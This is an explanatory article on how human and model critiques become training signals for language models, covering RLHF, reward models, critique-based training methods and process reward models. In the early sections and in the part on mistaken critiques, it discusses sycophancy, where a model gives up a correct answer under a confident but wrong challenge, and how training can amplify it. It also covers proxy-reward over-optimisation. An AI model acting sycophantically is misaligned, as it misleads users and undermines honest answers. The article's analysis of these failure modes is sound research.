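# Human challenges to a model's reasoning as a training signal: how the feedback loop works and where it fails

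## What is a human feedback loop, and what does a challenge to a model's reasoning add to it?

In a human feedback loop, people judge a language model's outputs, training shifts the model towards the outputs they judged better, and people then judge the changed model's outputs. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for ChatGPT and Anthropic for Claude. The judgements come from raters, whom developers pay to compare, score or correct outputs, and from users, who give feedback in passing when they click a thumbs-down button or tell the model that it has made a mistake.

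A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains that training repeatedly makes small adjustments to these numbers. The weights determine the probability of every possible response to a prompt, and researchers call the model a policy when they describe it this way. Feedback has a lasting effect only if it makes some responses more likely and others less likely.

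A challenge is feedback in which a person objects to something the model has inferred or concluded, whether or not the objection is right. Current models often write out their reasoning (the chain of thought) before or with the answer, so a person can object to a single step as well as to the conclusion.

For example, a user asks a model whether a price is higher, lower or unchanged after a shop raises it by 20% and then cuts it by 20%. The model answers that it is unchanged because the percentages cancel. The user correctly objects that a price of 100 rises to 120 and then falls by 24 (20% of 120) to 96.

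Suppose instead that the model had worked out 96, and the user objected that a 20% rise and a 20% fall cancel out, so the answer must be 100. This challenge is wrong, though it may sound just as confident as a correct one. A model that gives in to it is sycophantic, which means it agrees with or pleases the user rather than being accurate.

In a third case, the model correctly answers "lower" but explains that the price is lower because the cut came last. That reason is unsound. If the cut comes first, the price goes from 100 to 80 to 96, so it still ends lower, although by the model's reasoning it should end higher than it began.

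### Once round the loop

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described what became the standard form of the human feedback loop in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They used feedback from about 40 contractors to turn GPT-3, which only continued text, into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

Their process began with supervised fine-tuning. Raters wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and training made the model more likely to produce those responses, token by token. For the price question, a rater would write out 100, 120, 96, and the model would learn to imitate it. But this method requires a person to write every answer. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that it is much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, so the rest of the loop uses people's judgements of answers.

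Next, the model produced several responses to the same prompt, and a rater ranked them. Ouyang and colleagues showed raters four to nine responses at a time. One ranking provides a lot of data, because four responses give six pairwise comparisons and nine give 36.

From these pairs the developers fitted a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. The link between the numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

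P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

When two responses have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to prefer either one. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 means an 88% chance. Fitting adjusts the reward model until the gaps between its scores make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. Because only the gaps matter, a score has no meaning on its own, and a high score does not show that a response is correct.

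The raters' disagreements also carry over into the reward model. In the InstructGPT project, two raters agreed about 73% of the time. Reward models were 72% accurate at predicting the choices of the raters whose data they were trained on, and just under 70% accurate for other raters.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts and no human labels for this stage. Training optimises the reward model's score, which is called a proxy reward because it stands in for the quality the developers want.

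Left to itself, such training would chase the score wherever it led, so developers restrain it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the usual objective as follows:

expected reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the starting model.

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. For each response that the new policy gives, take the logarithm of how many times more probable that response has become, and average the results. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the policy comes to favour responses that the starting model seldom gave. The number β sets the optimisation pressure, that is, how far training moves the policy towards high-scoring responses. When β is large the penalty is light. (Ouyang and colleagues use the same letter for the weight on the penalty, which is the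 inverse, so their β rises as the pressure falls.)

The best possible policy for this objective has an exact form, which Shapira and colleagues use in their analysis. It multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(β × reward) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. A larger β means stronger pressure toward high reward. For example, a starting model might answer the price question with "unchanged" 80% of the time and "96" the other 20%, while raters prefer "96" in 73% of comparisons, which is a reward gap of 1. The share of "96" then rises from 20% to 40% at β = 1, 83% at β = 3 and 97% at β = 5, so under strong pressure the model gives "96" almost every time even though raters prefer it by only a moderate majority.

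The same arithmetic applies when the majority is wrong. If 73% of the comparisons had favoured "unchanged", the probability of the correct answer would have dropped from 20% to about 1% at β = 3. The penalty also limits over-optimisation, in which the proxy reward keeps rising after quality has stopped improving.

Ouyang and colleagues adjusted the weights with proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that needs a further model to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has the policy attempt the same prompt several times (64 in that work) and scores each attempt. Training then makes attempts that score above the group's mean more likely and those below it less likely. The scores in *DeepSeekMath* came from a reward model trained on automatic checks of mathematical answers, not on people's judgements.

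The updated policy writes different answers, raters judge those, and the loop repeats. Feedback on the current version's outputs is called on-policy feedback. It matters because a reward model trained only on an earlier version's mistakes may misjudge the current version's. In practice, the feedback is not always strictly on-policy. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from the supervised models, and only some from models already trained with reinforcement learning. Lambert says developers commonly count data from the same family of models as on-policy.

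In the first tests, which measured only preference, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They also preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

It is hard to establish how much of the feedback in today's loops comes from humans. Preference data is still in use, and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists it among the training material for Claude Opus 5. But Lambert reports that nobody outside the developers knows the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models, and that many new projects skip human data because of its cost. He puts a small contract with a data vendor at around $500,000.

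### What each form of challenge tells the trainer

Most objections enter the loop as a lower ranking. A rater who notices that the percentages do not cancel ranks that response second. Interfaces often also ask how much better the winner was. One early Anthropic project used an eight-point scale for this, but according to Lambert, the developers still reduced the answer to a binary choice before fitting the reward model. The reward model is then trained only on which response the rater preferred, without any record of where the other went wrong or whether the rater saw the error or merely disliked the tone.

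A preferred response may still be wrong, since it only has to be better than the others shown. The third price answer, "Lower, because the cut came last", is preferred to "unchanged", and the reward then applies to the whole text, including the bad reason. *DeepSeekMath* shows how this happens under outcome supervision, which trains on whether the final answer is right. The algorithm gives every token of a response the same credit.

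A mark on one step is more precise. The rater reads the chain of thought and accepts "100 rises to 120" but rejects "a fall of 20% brings it back to 100". Training on such marks is called process supervision, and it lets the algorithm credit different parts of one response differently. In the third case, the rater would reject "because the cut came last" even though the conclusion is correct. The trainer still has to guess what was wrong with the rejected step.

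A written critique gives the reason, which here is that the second 20% is a share of 120, not of 100. That explanation applies to every problem of this kind, whatever the numbers, and neither a ranking nor a mark conveys it. (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reflects a looser use of the word in the research literature, counting even a yes-or-no verdict on a single piece of behaviour as a critique.) But reinforcement learning of the kind described above uses numerical feedback, so a trainer who wants to use the explanation needs a further procedure to turn prose into changes in probabilities.

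If the rater instead writes out the corrected answer, the trainer can use it like any other demonstration. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), which describes an interface for collecting several kinds of feedback, says a demonstration can be used to train the policy directly or can be assigned the highest possible reward when fitting the reward model. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes corrections, which usually alter a few steps, from demonstrations, which usually run through a whole task. A corrected answer shows what to write, but not which of its differences from the original mattered. If a rater changes "unchanged" to "96" and also shortens the reply, the model is trained on both changes, though the rater may have meant to teach only the first.

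A user's pushback can resemble any of these, but no one has asked the user to give it in a fixed format. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied conversations between real users and chatbots, and adopted a scheme with four kinds of negative feedback: the user rephrases the request, says the answer is wrong, says it is wrong and how to correct it, or asks for clarification. The researchers labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the users' later messages, little of it praise.

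The praise was not always a good sign either, since some of it went to models that had complied with requests they should have refused. Unlike raters, users have no instructions to follow and have not passed a screening test, but they may know things a rater does not, such as whether the code ran.

All five forms record that someone objected, and sometimes why, but not whether the objection was sound. In the second price case, a mistaken user can push back, write a fluent critique and supply a "corrected" answer of 100. The resulting data will look just like data from the first case unless someone checks the arithmetic.

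### When arguing with a model changes its weights

When a user talks a deployed chatbot out of treating the percentages as cancelling, the correction doesn't last beyond that conversation. The objection affects the next reply because the model takes the conversation so far as its input, but the weights stay the same. If the user asks the same question in a fresh chat without the objection, the model is as likely to make the mistake as it was before. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) observes that models can often revise an answer well after such a follow-up, and that developers typically discard the information from these exchanges.

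A conversation can change a model's weights only if the developer selects it for training, and the developer first needs permission to use it. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that the company may train on individual users' chats unless they opt out, and that by default it does not train on data from business customers or its API. If a user who has opted out gives a response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still use the entire conversation for training.

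Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists four ways consumer chats can become available for training: the user has allowed it, the company has flagged the conversation for safety review, the user has sent feedback through the thumbs buttons, or the user has otherwise opted in. Both policies describe what a company may use, but not how the company chooses conversations from that pool or what it then does with a user's objection to the model's reasoning.

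Researchers also disagree about whether users' objections make good training material. Liu and colleagues took real exchanges in which the user had complained and had a stronger model rewrite the reply in light of the complaint. Training on these rewrites improved results on a test of short questions but not on one with longer, more complex questions.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that language models acting as judges are a poor measure of whether user feedback helps. They tested constructed cases with a known right answer alongside more natural ones, and found that revisions made with the feedback fixed the problem significantly more often than revisions made without it. The judges still often preferred the unfixed version.

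A result from the earlier study fits this explanation. Liu and colleagues used a reward model to compare the stronger model's rewrites with answers the stronger model had written from scratch. On one of their two datasets, the rewrites won 19% of the time when the reward model was not given the user's complaint and 48% when it was. The rewrites still won less than half the time, so faulty judging probably accounts for only part of the disappointing result.

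Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that needs no separate judge. It shows the model the user's follow-up, checks which tokens of the original reply become more or less probable, and trains the model towards those revised probabilities. They trained on about 14,000 logged conversations with real users, and most test scores rose modestly. They show that, under idealised assumptions, the method maximises the satisfaction of whichever user is speaking, so the user who insists on 96 and the user who insists on 100 would each push the weights towards their own answer.

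## How does a written critique change a model's weights?

When a critic points out that the second 20% is a share of 120, a model can often correct its answer from "unchanged" to 96, but the correction lasts only for that conversation. Most methods of training on critiques try to make this improvement last, so that the model answers 96 when it sees only the question.

The methods differ in which text they train the model to produce. Some use the corrected answer, some use the critique itself, and others adjust a few words where the answer went wrong. The choice matters when a critique is mistaken, because a developer can often check an answer against a known result but can rarely check a critique that way.

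### Training on the corrected answer

In imitation learning from language feedback (ILF), the earliest of these methods, people write the critiques. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, applied it to short Python programming tasks. They selected tasks on which every program written by CodeGen-Mono, a model with 6.1 billion weights, failed the unit tests, which run a program and check its results. For each task, a paid annotator chose a failed program and explained what was wrong and how to fix it. One annotator pointed out that a program meant to add the three lowest positive numbers in a list had to ignore zero and negative numbers.

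The researchers then gave the task, the failed program and the critique to a second copy of the model, which they had trained on repairs written by people. This copy used the critique to write new versions of the program, called refinements. The researchers kept the refinements that passed the tests and fine-tuned the original model on them, with only the task description as input.

For the price question, ILF would produce a training pair made up of the question and the refinement, "100, 120, 96". Fine-tuning makes each token of that answer more likely after the question, just as if a rater had written it. The pair doesn't include the critique, so the critique's words ("a share of 120") become more likely only if the refinement repeats them.

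In ILF, critiques help the trainer find answers worth imitating. Chen and colleagues define a target distribution in which a program's probability is proportional to e^(β × reward), where the reward is 1 if the program passes the tests and 0 if it fails. A model that almost never passes produces hardly any good samples to train on. The same model passes more often after reading a critique, and the trainer can collect those passing programs. Before training, the researchers checked this on tasks the model had never solved. With ten tries at a repair, it succeeded on 13.8% of the tasks with a relevant critique and 4.0% with unrelated feedback.

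After ILF, the share of test tasks that the model solved with a single program rose by 10 percentage points, or 38% in relative terms, which implies a rise from about 26% to 36%. ILF also beat fine-tuning on human-written repairs, and it beat fine-tuning on the dataset's own solutions by 14 points. These figures imply that training on the dataset's solutions left the model worse than no training. Critiques from a language model led to far lower pass rates than critiques from people, though this was with 2023 models.

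Summaries gave a similar result. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), fine-tuning GPT-3 on refinements worked better than fine-tuning it on summaries written by people, even though the human summaries were better. The researchers suggest that refinements are easier for the model to approximate. Combining ILF with binary judgements brought GPT-3 to roughly human level. In a simpler test of removing particular words, only models with 175 billion weights followed feedback accurately. The newer methods below mostly train models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

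ILF discards failed attempts, so it never makes a bad answer less likely. In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose Critique-GRPO, which learns from first attempts and refinements together. They had found that Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, still failed all four attempts at 29% of the training questions after ordinary reinforcement learning. GRPO, which rewards attempts that score above their group's mean, can't learn from these questions because every attempt scores zero.

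Suppose the model answers "unchanged" to the price question seven times. A critic explains the error, and the model tries again and answers "96". The trainer adds this refinement to the group, which brings the mean score to 0.125. The refinement is 0.875 above the mean, and each first attempt is 0.125 below it. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the refinement's text when given only the question, and less likely to produce the seven failures. A further adjustment gives extra weight to tokens the model would seldom have chosen, such as "96".

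In experiments with GPT-4o as the critic, Critique-GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning from 31.8% to 48.1%. GRPO with scores alone raised it to 41.7%. With the newer Qwen3-8B-Base, Critique-GRPO reached 65.9% and GRPO reached 60.7%.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method called Self Distillation. The model answers, reads a critique and answers again. Training then adjusts the probability that the model would give the second answer to the question alone, without the critique. The size of the adjustment is the second answer's reward minus the average reward of the first answers. If two of ten first answers to the price question are right, the average is 0.2, so a correct second answer of 96, with a reward of 1, gets an adjustment of 0.8.

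If the trainer had compared the second answers with one another, a critique that made all of them right would have taught the model nothing, because none would have been better than their average.

Song and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights and used a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, as the critic. On logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth, the trained model got 80% right on its first try, without any critique. A model trained using GRPO without critiques got 37%. The gains were smaller in mathematics. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Self Distillation scored 55% against GRPO's 53% with one training set, and 60% against 56% with another.

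They also tried leaving a critique between two attempts and simply rewarding both. On the same logic puzzles, the first attempt was then right 35% of the time, slightly less often than with no critiques at all. The model had an incentive to use critiques when they were there, but little to manage without them. (The results were not uniform. On another puzzle, this simple approach raised first-attempt accuracy from 12.5% to 95%.)

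### Training on the critique itself

The second method from Song and colleagues, Feedback Modeling, trains the model to predict the critic's response, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. Given the question and the answer "unchanged", the model becomes more likely to produce the critique "the second 20% is a share of 120". Feedback Modeling does not directly train the model to answer "96". Any benefit to the answer arises because the same weights produce both critiques and answers.

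Song and colleagues explain mathematically why this helps. A model that rarely succeeds is rarely rewarded, and its few successes may provide information about only some of the internal features it needs to develop. A critique of a failed attempt provides information every time. Their proof covers an idealised case in which the training data stay fixed. In practice, Feedback Modeling did better than Self Distillation on the logic puzzles (88%) and on MATH500 (57% and 64%), but worse on creative writing. The trained model can also criticise and revise its own answers when in use, although the improvement levels off after a few rounds.

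*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the feedback-conditional policy, which places the critique before the question and trains the model to produce the answer that received it. One training example would read "Incorrect, treats both percentages as shares of the same price", then the question, then the answer "unchanged". Another would begin with "Correct and clear" and end with the answer "96". The model learns to produce both answers, each following its own critique. To get good answers after training, the developer puts praise before the question, and the model produces the kind of answer that received such praise in training.

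In the ideal case, the probability of an answer is then

P(answer | question, praise) ∝ P(answer | question) × P(praise | question, answer),

where the first factor on the right comes from the starting model and the second from the critic. Take the model from the previous section that says "unchanged" 80% of the time and "96" 20% of the time. If the critic praises "96" on nine occasions out of ten and "unchanged" on one out of ten, the share of "96" rises to 69%. Luo and colleagues show that this is also the best policy for the usual objective of reinforcement learning, with the logarithm of the probability of praise as the reward. Their training never has to calculate that number, but the target is one that a scalar reward could define.

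In a second stage, the model generates answers conditioned on praise, receives new critiques of those answers and trains on them. Luo and colleagues used GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, in place of human critics. Qwen2.5-7B's average score on five mathematics tests rose from 27.0% to 28.8% in the first stage and to 38.7% in the second.

The model learned to respond to the words placed before the question. On MATH500, it scored 68.5% when those words were full of praise and 17.1% when they were harshly critical. This sensitivity caused a problem during training. Praise for conciseness led to shorter answers, which earned more such praise and became shorter still, so the researchers had to remove comments about length.

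Luo and colleagues used a correctness check in their first stage to choose one right and one wrong answer to each question, and they used the critic's scores to decide which comments counted as praise. They nevertheless present the method as needing no answer checker and no data filtering.

### Changing words at the point of the error

A critique of a long answer usually concerns only part of it. *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore turns each critique into rewards for specific spans of text. GPT-4o writes a critique of an answer, then uses it to list the answer's good and poor spans. The researchers train a smaller model to do the same, and this model grades the policy's answers during reinforcement learning. Every token in a good span gets a reward of +1, every token in a poor span gets −1, and the rest get 0.

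If the price answer reads "a 20% rise takes 100 to 120, and a 20% fall takes it back to 100", the words "takes 100 to 120" would get +1 and "takes it back to 100" would get −1. This makes the first phrase more likely and the second less likely. The algorithm also spreads part of each reward over the tokens that come before it. The probability that "back to 100" loses moves to other continuations, but a reward of −1 doesn't specify which. The correct continuation, "to 96", gains some of it, and so may "to 90", which is wrong. The critique's explanation affects the policy only through the choice of spans. Song and colleagues object to this kind of conversion because it reduces the text to numbers again.

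It still did better than training with a single score for the whole answer. On four code generation tests, an 8-billion-weight Llama model averaged 61.1% before this training and 66.1% after it. Reinforcement learning with one score per answer reached 62.5%, and ILF reached 62.3%.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a method that does supply the alternative wording. Composer 2.5 is a coding model from Cursor, which makes AI programming software. A single rollout (one complete attempt at a task, including reasoning and actions) can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so one bad step has hardly any effect on the final reward. To correct such a step, Cursor's developers insert a short hint just before it. Training then moves the token probabilities of the model without the hint (the student) towards those of the model with the hint (the teacher), for that step only.

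When the hint "Reminder: the second percentage applies to the new price" is placed before the faulty sentence, the teacher might give "96" a probability of 90%, while the student gives it 20%. Training then moves the student's probability towards 90%. In Cursor's example, the model tries to use a tool that does not exist. The hint lists the available tools, which shifts the teacher's probability from the missing tool to a valid one.

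The method resembles the one that Kleine Buening and colleagues applied to users' follow-up messages, except that the developer chooses the hint and where it goes. Cursor used it to change the model's coding style and how it communicates. In its announcement, Cursor does not give separate results for the method or specify whether people or a model write the hints.

### What a mistaken critique teaches

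None of these methods requires the critic to be right. Whether a critic's error affects the weights depends on what other checks the text must pass before it is used as a good example.

| Method | Who wrote the critiques | What could stop a mistaken one |
|---|---|---|
| ILF, for code | People | Researchers checked each critique, and unit tests checked each refinement |
| Critique-GRPO | GPT-4o in the results above | Comparison with the known answer |
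| Self Distillation | Qwen3-235B | The reward for the second answer |
| Feedback Modeling | Qwen3-235B | Nothing checks the critique, though rewards still apply to answers |
| Feedback-conditional policy | GPT-5-nano | Nothing |
| Text2Grad | GPT-4o, then a smaller model trained on its critiques | Nothing during policy training |
| Composer 2.5 | Not stated | Only the reward for the whole rollout |

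A critic might wrongly insist that a 20% rise and a 20% fall cancel out. In the code version of ILF, a refinement that followed similarly bad advice would fail its tests, wasting only the annotator's time. In Critique-GRPO, a refinement of "100" would score zero like the first attempts, so the question would have no effect on the weights. In Self Distillation, if first answers averaged 0.2, a second answer of "100" would get −0.2, making the critic's error less likely.

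This protection depends on a reliable reward. Summaries have no unit tests, so the summarisation version of ILF selected the refinement that best incorporated the feedback, which favours following the critic whether or not the critic is right. Song and colleagues used a language model to judge creative writing. Critique-GRPO also has a variant in which the critic's verdict sets the reward, so a critic who wrongly approved of "100" would cause that answer to be rewarded.

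A reliable check on the final answer does not check the reasoning. A refinement that repeats a critic's unsound reason still earns full reward if it reaches 96. Zhang and colleagues report that only 60% of the detailed critiques of Qwen2.5-7B's failed answers were valid. When they trained with GPT-4o as the critic, they had it rewrite any critique whose verdict disagreed with the known answer. This ensures that the verdict is correct, but the explanation before it may still be wrong.

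We also learn little from these experiments about what happens when a person objects to a right answer. The code version of ILF collected critiques only for failed programs. In the 2026 form of Critique-GRPO, the model refines its answers only if every first attempt has failed, and Song and colleagues generally ended an exchange once the model had answered correctly. Such training would hardly ever include a user who talks the model out of 96, so the model gets almost no practice at defending a right answer.

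The feedback-conditional policy has no such protection. If the critic praises "unchanged" nine times out of ten and "96" once, the formula above lowers the share of "96" from 20% to 3%. Luo and colleagues require only that feedback be "non-deceptive", but an honest mistake changes the result as much as a lie would.

They did test rougher feedback, written in the style of an ordinary user instead of a professional reviewer, and average accuracy fell only from 35.3% to 32.8%. But GPT-5-nano wrote both kinds of comment in a single response, so the test shows that the method can handle vague and emotional wording but doesn't show how well it handles the mistakes real users make.

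In Text2Grad, a mistaken critique would put −1 on "to 96". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that rewards with the wrong sign corrupt training directly, and their figures suggest that this happens often outside code. Of the tokens that the smaller grading model marked as poor, GPT-4o had also marked 84% as poor in code, 58% in summaries and 46% in general question answering. The other tokens need not all have the wrong sign, since GPT-4o may have left some of them neutral. Human reviewers were more positive, finding the annotations 82% to 94% accurate.

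If a hint in Cursor's method were wrong, the teacher would be wrong too, and training would move the student towards it. The reward for the whole rollout could in principle counteract this, but only weakly, because it barely reflects any single step, which is why Cursor uses hints.

### Does text teach more than a score?

A critique explains the failure, so a model should learn more from it than from a score. Song and colleagues tested this by replacing each critique with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct, leaving the rest of Self Distillation unchanged. Accuracy was lower on both the logic puzzles and MATH500.

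Before any training, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B another try at the questions it kept failing. When told only that its solution was wrong, the model corrected its answers to 7% of these questions, and adding the right answer did not help. With step-by-step critiques, it corrected 55%. The difference was smaller in training. The average score was 41.7% with plain GRPO, 43.5% with critiques that gave only the right answer, and 48.1% with full critiques, so about 4.6 points of the 6.4-point gain depended on the explanation.

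A detailed critique from a strong model may contain much of the solution. One critique that Zhang and colleagues reproduce gives the formula to use, outlines the remaining steps and ends with the correct answer. Song and colleagues' critic was about thirty times the size of the model it criticised. In both cases, the model being trained may have benefited from the critic's knowledge of the subject, which a developer could also provide as worked solutions.

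There is some evidence against this explanation. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with one that adds a worked solution from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, to each group of attempts. The method with the added solutions averaged only 43.5%. They also report that a model trained on its own critiques beat GRPO by 16.7 percentage points on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. That model had no stronger critic, but the test has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to five problems.

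Luo and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of the feedback's form from the effect of the critic's knowledge. They had GPT-5-nano produce a written comment and a score together, then used the comments to train a feedback-conditional policy and the scores to train with GRPO. The feedback-conditional policy averaged 38.7% on mathematics, and GRPO averaged 38.4%. On general reasoning, the feedback-conditional policy scored 47.8% against GRPO's 43.9%, but GRPO reached 47.5% when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on correct answers. Training on comments worked at least as well as training on scores from the same critic, but had no clear advantage.

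Text2Grad suggests that written critiques have a more limited benefit. When GPT-4o labelled spans without first writing out its reasoning, the trained model's average score on code fell from 66.1% to 59.2%, below the untrained model's. Writing the critique seems to have improved the labels, even though the policy received only numbers.

Wang and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's feedback with human feedback, a comparison that is rare among the newer methods. On summaries of Reddit posts, the two scored almost the same on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary (0.291 for GPT-4o and 0.286 for people). Human critiques were much better in the 2023 ILF study, but its tasks and models were different.

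The compared methods used only partly equal amounts of computation. Zhang and colleagues trained both Critique-GRPO and GRPO on eight answers per question. But the one refinement in each Critique-GRPO group came from a larger set, and producing that set took critiques and attempts that GRPO did not need. Self Distillation also uses a second attempt and a large critic, which ordinary GRPO does not. The fairer comparison is with the version that rewarded both attempts, and Self Distillation still scored higher on the logic puzzles, 80% to 35%. Wang and colleagues put Text2Grad's extra computation at about 10% per training step.

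Models wrote nearly all the critiques in the newer experiments, so human time was barely a factor in them. In the ILF code project, an annotated example took 27 minutes on average and cost $23, so the 195 examples that the researchers kept took about 88 hours. Each example included a repaired program as well as a critique, so these figures do not show how much time or money the critique alone took. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* that human critiques are more sample-efficient than demonstrations alone, but this refers to the number of examples, not hours. The newer studies do not compare an hour spent writing critiques with an hour spent ranking answers, and a developer would need that comparison before paying people to do either.

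## How are checks on individual reasoning steps used as a reward?

Developers have collected far more labels on individual reasoning steps than written critiques. One OpenAI project gathered about 800,000 step labels. Developers use these labels to train a process reward model, which predicts whether each step of a new response is right. Its scores can then serve as the reward for training the policy. This should catch the faulty reasoning in answers like "Lower, because the cut came last", which outcome supervision rewards because the conclusion is right.

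### Right answers with wrong steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of supervising a model's reasoning steps with supervising only its final answers. The DeepMind study used a model with 70 billion weights and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. One problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model trained on final answers worked out correctly that he uses six masks a day, but then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" before multiplying six by two to get the right answer, 12.

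To collect step labels, the researchers showed raters a problem, a reference solution and the model's solution. The raters marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that was incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. All earlier steps counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect. The researchers discarded about a fifth of the data, mostly because raters disagreed or the problem was ambiguous, which left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

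One study compared a model trained on final answers alone with a model trained to imitate people's worked solutions. The first got 16.6% of the problems wrong, and the second got 14.8% wrong. The difference in reasoning was much larger, with human raters finding a wrong step in 12.4% of the first model's correct solutions and 4.4% of the second's. A solution counted as correct if its final answer was right.

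The step marks added little here. For both of those models, a reward model trained only on final answers chose the best of 96 attempts. When a process reward model trained on the raters' marks replaced it for the second model, the share of correct answers with a wrong step in the solution fell from 4.4% to 3.5%. These figures are rough because they rest on 200 solutions per model and the raters often disagreed. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if an error counted only when both raters saw it, and 22.8% if one rater was enough.

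This is partly because the reward model trained on final answers had also learned to judge steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, because bad steps there are more likely to lead to results that people rate highly.

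### How OpenAI built PRM800K

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and about eighty times as many labels. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition questions.

Human labellers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. A positive step was correct and reasonable, and it moved the solution forward. A neutral step was correct and reasonable but made no progress, and any other step was negative. For the price question, "100 rises to 120" would be positive, "the question involves two percentages" would be neutral, and "a fall of 20% brings it back to 100" would be negative. The labellers knew the right final answer but did not see a worked solution, because the researchers did not want to favour one method. In the main phase, labellers stopped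 at the first negative step.

Labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions before joining that phase. They also faced test questions during the work, and the researchers removed anyone whose accuracy slipped.

The researchers mostly showed labelers solutions that reached a wrong answer but that the current process reward model rated highly, because an obviously bad solution teaches a reward model little. The reward model had misjudged at least one step in each of these solutions. The researchers collected labels in ten rounds and retrained the reward model between rounds. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

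Because of this selection, only about 14% of all the solutions collected for PRM800K ended in a correct answer. Labellers therefore had few chances to reject faulty reasoning that led to a correct answer, which is the kind of example that motivates process supervision.

To test the reward models, the researchers had GPT-4 write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems and had each reward model pick one. The process reward model picked a solution with the right final answer 78.2% of the time. A reward model trained on final answers was well behind it, and only slightly better than majority voting, which takes the most common answer. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each, the process reward model was right 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the model trained on final answers and 61.3% for majority voting.

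The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so comparing them did not isolate the effect of the labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, using their large process reward model instead of humans to label them. Models trained on step labels outperformed those trained on final-answer labels at every quantity of data. This suggests that locating an error helps, but the experiment treated the large model's judgements as correct, so it cannot show how much human mistakes would matter.

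Both tests counted correct final answers, and neither used the step scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. Later work would have to test whether such training improves a model's reasoning.

### From step scores to a reward

A process reward model gives each step a probability of being correct, and a trainer who wants to compare whole solutions has to combine these numbers. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them to estimate the probability that every step is correct, so one doubtful step gives the whole solution a low score. If the three steps of a solution score 0.98, 0.95 and 0.30, the product is 0.28. If the last step scores 0.97 instead, the product is 0.90.

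Multiplying step scores also penalises long solutions. Twenty steps that each score 0.97 have a product of 0.54, although none of them looks suspect. Using the lowest step score instead avoids this, and it worked almost as well in the OpenAI tests (77.6% against 78.2%).

A trainer can also use the scores while the policy is still writing. In one of the DeepMind experiments, the policy proposed 96 versions of each next step and continued from the one the process reward model scored highest. The researchers then fine-tuned the policy on the finished solutions so that it would write such steps without the reward model. In reinforcement learning, the trainer can instead give a reward at the end of each step.

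### Labels from continuations

Human step labels are expensive, especially when the mathematics requires skilled raters. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) automated the labeling. They defined a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. To label a step, they had a language model finish the solution from that point eight times and compared each final answer with the known one.

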